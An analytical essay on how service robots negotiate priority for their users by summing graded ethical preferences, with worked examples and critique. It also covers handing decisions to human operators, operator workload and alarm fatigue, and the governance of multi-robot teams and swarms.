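Each user's profile grades a list of dispositions, such as "give precedence to injured people", mostly from 1 to 5. The designers assume the grades already exist, for example from questionnaires like Exosoul's. A user can have different grades for different places. She tells the robot which conditions apply to her, such as being injured. The robot can also add conditions itself, for instance when it learns from her boarding card that her gate has changed.

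The software adds four components to a robot. The mission controller runs the journey and detects when another robot needs the same resource. The context manager tracks the place and the user's conditions, and the ethics manager selects the grades for that place. The negotiation manager exchanges offers with the other robot and sends the result to the mission controller.

An offer names the contested task, such as taking the lift, and discloses some of the sender's conditions. The robots take turns, and each adds one condition per offer, starting with those its own user grades highest. The receiving robot then calculates

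U = (total grade of the conditions in the offer) − (total grade of all its own user's conditions).

Both totals use the grades in the receiving user's profile. If U is greater than 0, the robot accepts and lets the other go first. If not, it makes a counteroffer. If both robots have disclosed everything and neither has accepted, the negotiation ends without agreement.

In the airport example, Bob's robot starts.

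| Offer | Calculation by the other robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is elderly | 2 − 4 = −2 | Alice's robot refuses |
| Alice is injured | The paper gives no figures | Bob's robot refuses |
| Bob is elderly and about to miss his flight | (2 + 5) − 4 = 3 | Alice's robot accepts |

Alice's total of 4 is 3 for her injury plus apparently 1 for her fear of flying, which the published grades omit.

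The main strength of this rule is that neither robot has to compare Alice's values with Bob's. Alice's robot gives way because, by her own standards, Bob has the better claim. The robots also exchange only conditions, not profiles.

The rule works less well when both users are generous. Suppose Alice grades old age 5 and injury 1, while Bob grades them the other way round. Each robot would accept the other's first offer, so whichever robot made the first offer would win, even though both users had a clear view about which user should go first.

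### One grade changes the result

The designers published fuller profiles of Alice and Bob for their experiments, including profiles for a scenario in which the two meet in a narrow hospital corridor. In this version, Alice is also pregnant, and Bob has hurt his leg in a fall. The table is based on the assumption that her pre-natal care and his age-related health problems both count as medical needs.

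| Reason for precedence | Applies to | Bob's grade | Alice's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical needs | Both | 4 | 4 |
| Injury | Both | 3 | 4 |
| Emotional distress | Both | 3 | 3 |
| Pregnancy | Alice | 3 | 3 |
| Stress in crowds | Alice | 1 | 3 |
| Not a native speaker | Bob | 2 | 2 |
| Old age | Bob | 1 | 3 |
| **Total for Alice** | | **14** | **17** |
| **Total for Bob** | | **13** | **16** |

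Alice has the better claim under Bob's grades, 14 to 13, so his robot gives way. She also has the better claim under her own grades, so her robot would not have given way to Bob. Alice goes first, as she did in the experiments.

This result comes from Bob giving 4 points to pregnancy and stress in crowds, but only 3 to old age and speaking a foreign language. The paper attributes it instead to his willingness to put injured people and those with medical needs first, but both people are injured and have medical needs, so these grades cancel out.

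Suppose Bob raises his grade for old age from 1 to 2. The totals on his side are now tied at 14, and his robot no longer gives way. Alice's robot still refuses, so the two robots reach no agreement. Raising the grade to 5 would not help Bob further, because his profile can only stop his own robot from giving way. He can go first by agreement only if Alice's profile favours him.

This gives users a reason to write selfish profiles. Someone who grades his own conditions 5 and everything else 0 will never give way, while more generous people will sometimes give way to him. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) respond to a similar worry in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* by arguing that a user's grades apply to everybody and so do not privilege her. But Bob is old, so a high grade for old age favours him every time he uses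 a lift. Reichert and colleagues also want robots to verify some claims, for instance by scanning a boarding pass. That would catch a false claim of an emergency, but a robot cannot check whether someone sincerely holds the values in his profile.

The hospital example also shows the limits of gradual disclosure. Alice's robot has to reveal all five of her conditions, including her pregnancy, before her total exceeds 13. When a negotiation fails, both robots have disclosed everything. The robots delete the offers afterwards. Users can withhold a condition, but doing so weakens their claim.

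### The experiments

The designers ran the software on two TurtleBot 4s, small wheeled robots. They invented ten users, with 17 dispositions and 27 possible conditions between them. The robots negotiated for each of the 45 possible pairs of users four times in the airport and four times in the hospital, for a total of 360 runs.

| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 180 | 180 |
| Agreement | 140 (77.8%) | 132 (73.3%) |
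| No agreement | 40 (22.2%) | 48 (26.7%) |

Every result matched the one a researcher had worked out by hand and a second had independently checked. Each pair always got the same result in the same place, whichever robot started. The 140 agreements in the airport therefore represent only 35 separate successes, one for each pair. For 16 pairs, the result in the hospital differed from the result in the airport, so it matters that users can set different grades for different places.

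These tests confirm that the software adds and compares the grades correctly. The agreement rate depends on how generous the invented users are, so it does not show how often real users' robots would agree. No real user supplied a profile or judged whether an outcome was acceptable, and the designers plan to study this next.

Negotiations took 0.67 seconds on average and never more than 1.07. To test larger profiles, the designers generated users at random. Negotiation times ranged from about 0.3 seconds with 25 dispositions and a tenth of the conditions active to 11.5 seconds with 100 dispositions and every condition active. Running the software on an external computer roughly halved these times. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of offers, while the size of the profile by itself had little effect. Speed should not be a problem in practice, since none of the ten invented people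 had more than eight active conditions.

### When neither robot gives way

Almost a quarter of the runs ended without agreement. When the robots can't agree, they follow a built-in rule, such as first come, first served, and the losing robot waits, finds another lift or plans a different route. The designers describe such rules as informed by hard ethics, but the law seldom specifies who may enter a lift first. Exosoul's essay on human dignity uses service in order of arrival as an example of a default that can stop people from acting on their values, which is the kind of default the project set out to replace.

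RobEthiChor transfers priority between robots but never transfers control to a person, and the robots negotiate without asking Alice or Bob. The paper suggests at one point that the robots could hand control to their users, who would then negotiate face to face. However, the algorithm can only end in winning, losing or no agreement, and none of these leads to a handover. The paper later says that users only provide input and do not intervene to resolve conflicts.

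In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) do give people this role. When a system can't resolve a conflict of values by itself, the people concerned arbitrate, either before the system goes into use or while it is running, and the system records what they decided and why. In the case study, a patient wears a set of health sensors. One conflict arises when she asks the sensors to stop and doesn't consent to an alert, although her readings suggest that she is in danger.

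Whether a failed negotiation should lead to a handover depends on what a person could add and how much harm the built-in rule might do. At an airport lift, finding a member of staff would probably take longer than waiting for the next ride, so first come, first served is good enough. The same rule would be a poor way to decide who gets an urgent scan. The hospital profiles include a disposition to prioritise people who need urgent diagnosis. But how urgently someone needs a scan is a medical question, not a matter of Alice's and Bob's preferences, so a clinician should decide it from the start.

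Choosing who receives control is difficult because both users are parties to the dispute. If the robots let Alice decide who goes first, they have in effect given her the lift. But Alice and Bob are each entitled to give up their own place, so each robot could ask its user whether to let the other person go first. If exactly one agrees, the dispute is over. If both agree or both refuse, the robots can apply the built-in rule or, when more is at stake, call someone neutral who has authority over the resource. They would also need a time limit, as Friday did, in case a user doesn't answer.

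This would preserve most of the advantages of negotiating through robots. The designers point out that Alice and Bob may not share a language, may be shy or may want to keep their conditions private. Alice can answer a question from her own robot without speaking to Bob.

In a small pilot study, the Open Roboethics initiative asked eight people how a robot delivering mail should behave towards someone who wants the same lift, according to Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). When the mail was urgent, they thought the robot should explain this and ask whether the person was in a hurry, even if the person was in a wheelchair. They thought doing nothing was the least appropriate response. When the mail was not urgent, they wanted the robot to yield. The study supports having robots ask people rather than follow a fixed order of priority, but eight people are too few to establish a norm,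 and this robot had no passenger.

The totals could also help a robot judge whether its user is worth asking. In the hospital, Bob is one point away from giving way after he raises his grade for old age, so he might well say yes. In the airport version of the same profiles, Bob's grades give him 14 points and Alice 9, while Alice's give her 13 and Bob 10. Neither is close to giving way, so a question would more likely just delay them. The software currently reports both cases as "no agreement".

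### Can ethical preferences be added?

Memon, Scoccia and colleagues outlined RobEthiChor's predecessor in 2023 in *Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!* In the paper's example, two self-driving cars compete for the nearest parking space at a hospital, and both passengers have an emergency. Each passenger's profile lists ethical principles in order of importance, without grades to add up. If every option breaches some principle, the car breaches the least important ones. The cars exchange offers, and if they can't agree, they consider only hard ethics.

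Ranking principles by importance does not settle whether one major principle outweighs several minor ones. Memon and colleagues, who had not yet built their system, left this open. They suggested several tactics, such as having a car protect the most important principles first or protect as many as possible. RobEthiChor replaced the ranking with grades and added them up, which made the design much easier to build but committed every user to the same way of weighing principles against each other.

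Adding up the grades can give strange results. In the airport example, Alice gives 5 points to people in an emergency, 3 to injured people, 2 to elderly people and 2 to people travelling with a pet. An injured old man with a cat therefore scores 7 and goes ahead of someone whose only condition is an emergency. If Alice had used the grades 5, 2, 1 and 1 instead, her order of importance would be the same, but he would score 4 and have to wait. The paper formally defines a profile as an order, yet the result depends on the gaps between the grades, and nobody has asked Alice what she means by those gaps.

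The total also depends on how the designers divide the list of conditions. In the hospital, Alice's pregnancy counts twice, as pregnancy and as a medical need for pre-natal care. If the app treated these as a single condition worth 3 points, she would lose 4 points on both scales. Bob would then lead by 13 to 10 on his own grades and by 16 to 13 on Alice's. Alice's robot would give way and Bob would go first, although neither person's health or values had changed.

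The designers link their calculation to utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much good they do overall. The sum counts a person's approved reasons, weighting each by how strongly the other user approves of it. But the grades do not measure how much Alice or Bob would gain by going first. Bob has far more to lose from a short wait if his flight leaves in five minutes than if it leaves in thirty, yet the condition can only be true or false.

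Some philosophers doubt that such weights exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* cites David Wiggins for the idea that two values are incommensurable if there is no general way to trade them off. Martijn Boot argues that incommensurability often makes it impossible to give competing values determinate weights, so a decision that depends on weighing them cannot be fully justified. By contrast, Ruth Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that things of value are never incomparable, because there are more ways to compare them than people usually suppose. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that their values can be added on a single scale.

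*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same point about utility functions in general, which treat distinct human values as always commensurable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that AI agents never identify incommensurability, and that data about people's behaviour rarely distinguish it from equality or uncertainty. A total of 14 against 14 is ambiguous in the same way. If Bob considers the two claims equally good, tossing a coin would be fair. But if he has no idea how to compare a pregnancy with old age, he might want to think about it or leave the decision to someone else.

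The grades can still be useful. People do let others go first, usually without much thought, so a rough sum that users can inspect and correct may be adequate for a lift or a corridor. Designers could easily improve it by showing users what their grades imply. Alice would probably change hers if the app showed her that an injured old man with a cat goes before an emergency. She might also want a firm rule that emergencies always come first, which a sum cannot guarantee.

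Combining moral preferences from different contexts can cause a further problem. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that many ways of doing so violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires that an option everybody prefers should also win overall. The paper relates this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern holds in every group but reverses when the groups are pooled.

| Place | Approves of putting elderly people first | Approves of putting injured people first |
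|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Airport | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Both together | 39 of 110 (35%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

In both places, Alice approves more often of putting elderly people first, but combining the figures makes it look as if she approves less often. RobEthiChor avoids this mistake by keeping separate grades for each place, but an app that filled in missing grades from all of a user's earlier answers could easily make it.

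### More than two users

RobEthiChor handles two robots at a time, but Reichert and colleagues adapt it to a single robot that serves several people. In their example, the robot is guiding Alice and her small child to a toilet when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to take him to a pharmacy. The robot negotiates on behalf of both users, switching between their profiles, and deletes the data of the user who does not get priority. In simulation, the outcomes of all 90 test cases matched those the researchers had worked out in advance. Each decision took roughly 1 to 1.6 seconds, most of it spent loading the second user's data. If the negotiation fails, the robot again applies a rule such as first come, first served.

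Reichert and colleagues suggest handling more than two users through several negotiations in pairs, but they have no rule yet for combining the results. Such a rule would need to handle circular results. Suppose Alice is injured, Bob is elderly and Carol is pregnant, and they grade these conditions as follows.

| | Injury | Old age | Pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's grades | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob's grades | 1 | 2 | 3 |
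| Carol's grades | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Alice gives way to Bob, Bob gives way to Carol, and Carol gives way to Alice. Each pair reaches a clear agreement, but the three agreements together don't determine who goes first. All three users are generous and honest, so better profiles would not solve the problem.

With several users, one agent acting for everybody may also work better than one for each. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements using software agents based on language models. In one setting, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and an agent can fit a patient in only by moving somebody else's routine appointment. The researchers counted the outcome as a success only if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

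Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 84.3 per cent of cases when one agent handled all the callers, but in 70.5 per cent when each caller had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 74.2 to 65.3 per cent. The separate agents often had the information they needed but offered the patient a later day or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions, such as a rule against putting off urgent patients, raised the separate agents' success rates to 95.3 per cent for Opus and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet, above those of the single agent.

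RobEthiChor's fixed procedure rules out the ways these agents failed, because it always ends with a result. But the comparison suggests that a shared rule about whose need comes first can matter more than giving each person a separate representative. Hospital staff could write such a rule for medical needs and have the robots follow their users' profiles in other matters.

### Ethical uncertainty and the limits of negotiation

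Three of RobEthiChor's designers and a colleague proposed a broader programme in February 2026, in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*. They describe an "ethical uncertainty" that remains even after a user has stated her preferences, because designers can't observe everyone's ethical expectations in advance, these expectations change with circumstances, and people can interpret the same words in different ways. For example, Alice may have been thinking of a heart attack when she gave a grade of 5 to "the ones in emergency", but in the airport RobEthiChor applies that grade to a man who may miss his flight.

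The paper uses an environmental monitoring drone to illustrate the problem. More frequent flights produce better data, but they also disturb wildlife and intrude on people who live nearby. The acceptable level of disturbance may depend on the season, the place and the mood of the community. The paper therefore recommends that designers specify how the drone should collect, update and apply preferences, but leave the preferences themselves to be determined once it is in use.

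Hard ethics, such as aviation safety rules and airspace restrictions, defines what the drone may do, and negotiation takes place only within those limits. The drone could agree to take blurrier pictures near houses in return for flying more often, but it could not agree to enter closed airspace, even if everyone involved wanted the data.

A good argument for this limit is that negotiators are entitled to give up only their own interests, while safety rules mostly protect other people. Without the limit, two users could agree on something that suited them both but endangered a third person. Fixed limits also make a selfish profile less dangerous, because its user can obtain only lawful outcomes.

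But the limit protects outsiders only as well as the law does. Aviation rules may keep a drone from hitting a house without restricting how often it flies past the bedroom window. Floridi's condition for soft ethics is that the law is already morally sound. Where it isn't, negotiators will divide up benefits at the expense of people the law has overlooked.

The February paper also rejects a central part of RobEthiChor, which combines different values into a single utility function. The paper describes conflicts among human, social and environmental values as often incommensurable, and calls for negotiation that does not combine them this way. The system by Reichert and colleagues, published four months later with two of the same researchers among its authors, also uses a single utility function. The February paper sets out research questions but proposes no method, so for now the only working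 systems are the ones that add up grades.

### People with no robot to represent them

The drone's neighbours did not hire it and may not know that it negotiates. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* asks how to account for people who cannot or do not take part, and points out that choosing the participants is an ethical decision. Wildlife cannot take part, so somebody would have to represent it, and the result could depend on whether a conservation agency or the drone's operator does so.

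RobEthiChor cannot treat people without a profile as parties to a negotiation. If a mother with a pushchair is waiting at the lift, two robots may negotiate about which of them goes first without including her. The simplest solution would be for robots always to yield to people, but then a passenger in a robot-guided wheelchair would always have to wait for others. Many people would probably still expect robots to yield, since Nesta, a British innovation charity, reports that people in a 2024 European study generally expected a robot to wait and let the human enter the lift first.

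Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, surveyed 86 people about conflicts with robots and found that respondents gave a robot more priority when they could see the person it represented. An empty car on its way to collect a disabled passenger may therefore get less consideration than it should. Babel and colleagues also recognise the opposite danger, that owners of expensive robots could gain priority over poorer people without robots.

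Letting two robots swap their own places in a queue, but not move anyone else, would remove some of this danger. If Alice is second and Bob is fifth, they can swap without making the people in third and fourth place worse off. If Alice's robot instead lets Bob in ahead of her, both of those people move back one place because of an agreement they had no part in. Alice loses more by swapping, since she drops to fifth place instead of third, so her robot should ask her before it agrees.

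## One operator, several robots: experiments on switching control

Alice has only one robot, which might interrupt her to ask whether Bob could take the lift first. A rescue worker may supervise several, and two of them may need her at once.

### Conflicts over a single robot

Passing control back and forth can be difficult even with one robot. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) tested a system in which either the operator or the software could start a transfer of control. The operators drove a wheeled robot, relying only on its camera feed and a map. They could steer it with a joypad or click on a destination and let it drive there.

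The software decided when to switch by measuring speed. A route planner calculated how fast the robot should be approaching its goal if nothing unexpected was in the way. The software subtracted the robot's actual speed to get an error, e, and smoothed it over time:

E(now) = 0.06 × e(now) + 0.94 × E(before).

Each new reading has a weight of only 6 per cent in the smoothed error, so a brief stop barely raises it. If the robot stands still, the error is at its maximum of 0.1 metres per second, and the smoothed error takes 20 readings to rise from zero to above 0.07.

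The first version switched whenever the error passed 0.07, a threshold chosen to match when operators had switched in an earlier experiment. In a pilot test, it switched far too often. The final version used fuzzy logic, as Narayanan's car did, and switched only if the error was large and the robot was not reversing, since a reversing robot is probably getting out of a tight space.

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. At some points, artificial sensor noise disrupted the robot's own navigation, and at others the operator had to solve puzzles about rotated shapes. In the second, 12 people used a real robot to search part of a university building for hazard signs and stuffed animals, and marked what they found on a floor plan. A meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one.

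| Experiment | Who could switch | Average time | Workload score | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Operator | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulated robot | Software | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulated robot | Either | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Real robot | Nobody (joypad only) | 366.3 s | 38.9 | None |
| Real robot | Operator | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot | Either | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 |

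In the simulation, people finished about 11 per cent faster when either they or the software could switch control than when only they could. But they had completed the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement. On average, the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in a run, and it started none for four participants. Its main benefit may have been reassurance. One participant said that if the operator neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful".

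In a workload questionnaire, operators rated the task least demanding when they had no say over switching. A low workload score is therefore poor evidence that an arrangement respects the operator's authority.

The second experiment varied the order of the modes to cancel out practice effects, and the advantage of mixed initiative disappeared. Operators were clearly faster when they controlled the switching themselves than when they had only a joypad. Mixed initiative fell between the two, and with 12 participants its difference from either was not statistically significant.

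Chiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, while others struggled through a doorway that a box had narrowed. The software detected only that the robot was not approaching its goal at the expected speed, so it switched to autonomous driving, and the operators switched back. In an average run the software switched control 3.4 times and the operators 11.7 times, compared with 9.1 times for operators when only they could switch. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, though it may have intervened more when people were already struggling.

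An operator who stops to check whether a victim is alive also makes no progress towards the next room. Because the software measures performance by this progress, it would rate her poorly and take control while she was making the judgement that most needs a person.

Chiou and colleagues suggest software that predicts what the operator is trying to do, explains why it switches control, and negotiates over control, so that the operator could refuse to hand over in the middle of a manoeuvre. *Negotiating Control* (Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou, 2024) outlines such a design but does not test it. One part of the system learns how to act, partly from records of what operators did when they had control. A second part checks the robot's behaviour against logical rules that represent social and ethical norms, and a negotiation module settles disagreements about who should be in control.

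Negotiating takes attention too, which a busy operator may not have. As a simpler remedy, once she has taken control back, the software could leave it with her until she releases it, loses the connection or stops responding. The version that Chiou and colleagues tested could switch control again after only a couple of seconds.

### How many robots one person can serve

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, give an equation for fan-out, the number of robots one person can look after. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long the operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she can expect to need to bring it back to its best. Then

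fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can serve 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots. While the first robot works alone, she has time to attend to four others before it needs her again.

This fan-out is an upper limit, since it leaves her no spare time and applies only if no robot's performance depends on another's. The interaction time also has to include the time she needs to work out what a robot has been doing since she last looked. If that adds 5 seconds, the interaction time rises to 20 seconds and the fan-out falls to four.

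Designers can increase neglect time by giving robots more autonomy, but this usually limits what the robots can do. For *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (2001), Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues built an interface that let one person run two robots at five levels of autonomy, with a queue showing which robot needed attention. A robot under direct control could do the most but became useless as soon as the operator turned away. A fully autonomous robot could be left alone for a long time but could only wander and map its surroundings.

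Experiments with operators suggest that the formula is too optimistic. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common models both overestimate how many robots people can manage. It separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. If an operator relies on a robot too little and checks it every 30 seconds when it could work alone for 60, the simple formula gives 30/15 + 1 = 3 robots instead of 60/15 + 1 = 5.

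An operator can also handle more robots by instructing them together. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) describes two robot arms that take apart electric-car batteries. The operator writes in ordinary language what she wants removed, and language models turn this into a sequence of steps for both arms. She can check and change the order before the arms move, and take control at any time. In tests with human participants, the researchers measured how long this took and how demanding it felt, and they report that it required little effort. One instruction therefore covers two robots, but an ethical question about one arm's next step would still need a separate answer.

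Fan-out does not account for ethical questions. It is based on the assumption that a robot needs attention because its performance is declining, but a robot that could work perfectly for an hour may meet an ethical question in the first minute.

### The load from ethical questions

Suppose that ten robots each ask an ethical question every 20 minutes, and that the operator needs 3 minutes to answer one. Her load, the share of her time needed for answers, is 10 × 3/20 = 1.5. She receives 30 questions an hour and can answer 20, so the queue grows for as long as the robots keep working. After four hours, 40 questions are waiting, and she will not reach a new one for two hours.

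With six robots the load is 0.9, and she can keep up on average. But questions seldom arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each answer takes exactly 3 minutes, queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts on a question:

wait = load × 3 / (2 × (1 − load)) minutes.

| Robots | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 minutes |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.3 minutes |
| 5 | 0.75 | 4.5 minutes |
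| 6 | 0.9 | 13.5 minutes |
| 10 | 1.5 | Grows without limit |

Going from four robots to six makes the wait six times as long. A thirteen-minute wait may be acceptable if a robot is asking whether to enter somebody's bedroom to clean it, but not if it has found two injured people and can help only one. Designers who want prompt answers therefore have to leave the operator idle for much of her shift, and an employer may be reluctant to pay for that.

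The queue cannot grow without limit if each robot stops work until it gets an answer. Each of the ten robots then works for 20 minutes, waits about 7 minutes for the operator and gets its answer in another 3, so together they do the work of fewer than seven robots working without interruption. A second operator would help more, because each operator would then have five robots and a load of 0.75.

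These figures also depend on the questions being independent. A gas leak or a collapsed wall may lead every robot in the building to ask the same question within a minute, much as a power cut led Waymo's cars to ask for help at the same time. A robot therefore needs something safe to do while it waits, and the queue needs to put urgent questions first, so that one about an injured person does not wait behind one about a bedroom.

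### Why too many requests produce unthinking approval

An operator with too many questions can also catch up by thinking less about each one. With ten robots, she must average under 2 minutes per question to keep up. If she approves everything after 20 seconds, her load falls from 1.5 to about 0.17 and the queue disappears, which would look like a great improvement to a manager who checked only waiting times.

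In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal on how AI agents and people should pass tasks to one another, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that people may come to approve requests by habit if an agent sends them too often. They compare this to alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to constant and often false alarms. They do not test the claim, but the mechanism is easy to understand. If 95 of every 100 requests deserve approval, an operator who approves all of them without reading is right 95 per cent of the time. She gets almost no sign that anything is wrong until one of the other five causes harm, and she may then be blamed for a decision she made in name only.

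Their remedy is to slow people down on critical or uncertain matters, for example by requiring a justification, and to let routine matters through without a question. This could improve the answers, but it takes time. If writing a justification adds a minute to each answer, the load from six robots rises from 0.9 to 1.2 and the queue starts to grow. Designers can therefore demand more thought per question only if they also reduce the number of questions. One way is to replace a question that always gets the same answer with a rule, provided somebody reviews the rule instead of just copying the operator's habits.

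### Learning who should do what

In a team with several operators, a question can go to whoever is free. Researchers at Purdue University have trained software to distribute work in such teams. The earlier version, described in *Initial Task Assignment in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), assigns tasks before a mission starts. It can also decide how people and robots work together and how much autonomy each robot has. The later version, described in *Adaptive Task Allocation in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams under Team Heterogeneity* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), can redistribute tasks during the mission.

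The example is a search for pollution leaking from factories and warehouses. A robot photographs a suspicious site, alone or with an operator's guidance, and then a person or the robot's software classifies the site as hazardous or not. At each step, one part of the system checks whether to redistribute the work, and another works out how. It takes account of each operator's skill, workload and estimated fatigue, and of delayed reports from the robots.

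The software learns by reinforcement. It tries many allocations and increasingly chooses those that earn the most points. A correct judgement earns 15, 25 or 35 points depending on its difficulty, and a wrong one loses the same number. The software also loses points for redistributing tasks often or drastically. Yuan and colleagues tested it on simulated teams of up to 12 people and 16 robots, where it scored higher than methods that only assigned tasks at the start or only redistributed them later. It also outscored a version that redistributed tasks at every step, which fits what Chiou and colleagues observed about excessive switching. But the operators were simulated with formulas, so the tests did not cover how people might resent an allocation or insist on making a decision.

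The software optimises the points without taking into account who is entitled to decide. Suppose a person would judge a difficult picture correctly 80 per cent of the time and a robot 85 per cent. The person's judgement is worth 35 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 21 points on average and the robot's 24.5, which favours giving the picture to the robot. If the judgement determines whether a family has to leave its home, there may be good grounds for a person to make it anyway. As with Friday, the designer could use a firm constraint to reserve such decisions for people and let the software distribute the rest.

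The scoring involves an ethical judgement. Missing a real leak loses as many points as raising a false alarm, although a missed leak may poison people and a false alarm may only waste an afternoon. The experiment needed some scoring rule, but a real team would have to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one leak.

The estimates of fatigue could still be useful for ethical handovers. Software that estimates which operators are tired or busy can send a difficult question to somebody fit to answer it, as long as it chooses among people with the authority to answer.

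### Agreeing the conditions before a mission

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose settling much of this in advance. In their example, a robot has orders to watch a building when a civilian nearby needs help to get away. They think the robot should ask a human teammate to decide whether it keeps watching or helps the civilian.

Before the mission, the team would write a "concept of operations", a document that specifies how people and robots will work together. It would state which tasks a robot may do alone, which need supervision and which a person must control directly. It would also state the conditions for changing the level of autonomy, especially if the robot will trigger the change itself, and who bears moral and legal responsibility for what the robots do. Webb and Hunt acknowledge that a team assembled in an emergency would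 have little time to write this document, so they suggest standard versions for fields such as the emergency services.

The conditions for switching control depend on how far people trust the robot and how much is morally at stake. An unreliable drone flying near civilians would have to hand back control, while a slow, trusted robot mapping an empty building could work alone. The decision is harder when people trust the robot but a great deal is at stake. Webb and Hunt argue that some choices demand more trust than a robot can or should obtain, so a person has to make them or at least supervise closely. Without this limit, a long record of good performance would eventually entitle the robot to choose between the building and the civilian.

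They also want robots to estimate people's trust during a mission, from signs such as how often operators intervene or how closely people and robots coordinate their movements. The second sign comes from an experiment in which 22 participants each searched a large space with two robots. Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. When the experimenters interrupted communication, one participant complained, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Interviews suggested that a robot that stayed close but did not respond was especially frustrating.

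A civilian beside a robot that is waiting in an operator's queue might not realize it has asked for help, so the robot should say so. The concept of operations should specify what the robot does while it waits. Staying with the civilian seems the better default in most cases, since the robot can return to the building later, although it may miss something there. Without a default, the robot will probably carry on with its last order, leaving the civilian to wait for an answer that may come too late.

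The document would express the values of the team, its commanders and the law. The civilian does not help write it, so a representative of the public should probably review it. Webb and Hunt do allow for people outside the team, such as political decision-makers. They have not yet tested the whole scheme on a mission.

### How a robot would recognise such a choice

A robot can refer a choice to a person only if it detects that there is a choice to make. In the example, it would have to detect the civilian, work out that she needs help and that it could help her, and recognize that doing so would leave the building unwatched. A robot with software only for watching doors might classify her as an obstacle and drive around her.

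*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) describes a firefighting robot that would make ordinary decisions itself and refer "morally sensitive" situations to the operator. Researchers would first ask many people which features make a situation sensitive, such as the number of victims, how long the fire has burned and the risk of collapse. The robot would then use these features to predict how sensitive a new situation is. Verhagen and colleagues discussed with five experts how to measure whether this gives people meaningful control, but they did not test whether a robot can recognise morally sensitive situations.

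They define a situation as morally sensitive if an action in it can affect another person's welfare, rights or values, even indirectly. Almost everything a robot does in a burning house meets this definition, so the designers also have to decide how sensitive a situation must be before the robot calls the operator. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 situations need a person's judgement, and the robot detects 90 per cent of these but wrongly refers 5 per cent of the others.

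| | Robot refers it | Robot decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 situations that need a person | 9 | 1 |
| 990 that do not | About 50 | About 940 |

The operator receives about 59 requests, and only nine of them need her judgement. Alarm fatigue starts this way, even though the robot is fairly accurate. If the designers make the robot cautious enough to catch the tenth situation that needs her judgement, it will also send more unnecessary requests.

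The missed situation is more dangerous, because the robot makes the decision without alerting anyone. Verhagen and colleagues therefore have the operator supervise the robot and step in when it wrongly keeps a decision. They would count how often she steps in and how often she fails to. This is a sensible check with one robot, but an operator cannot watch ten at once, and while she answers a question from one robot, she is likely to miss what another is doing.

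A robot might be able to detect a conflict between its instructions more easily than it could measure how morally sensitive a situation is. If its rules include both "watch the building" and "help anyone who asks", software can detect that the robot cannot do both. The robot would still overlook any duty that its designers left out, and it might not recognize that a civilian needed help if the person was too frightened to ask.

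### Why a swarm has no single decision to hand over

Fan-out assumes that an operator can deal with one robot at a time, but in a swarm the behaviour that matters comes from many robots together. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* that no central computer directs a swarm. Each robot chooses its next action from what it senses nearby and perhaps from its neighbours' messages, and the group's behaviour emerges from these local interactions. A swarm may contain from tens to millions of robots. Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial use when they wrote, though researchers had demonstrated swarms for various tasks.

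Suppose a hundred small robots are collecting debris after a flood. Each moves towards the nearest piece and keeps a short distance from its neighbours. A lot of debris has washed up against the door of a shelter, so the robots gather there and block the way out, although none of them chose to block it. When RobEthiChor's robots negotiate over a lift, they at least make a choice between two people that they could refer to somebody, whereas the swarm never makes a choice of that kind.

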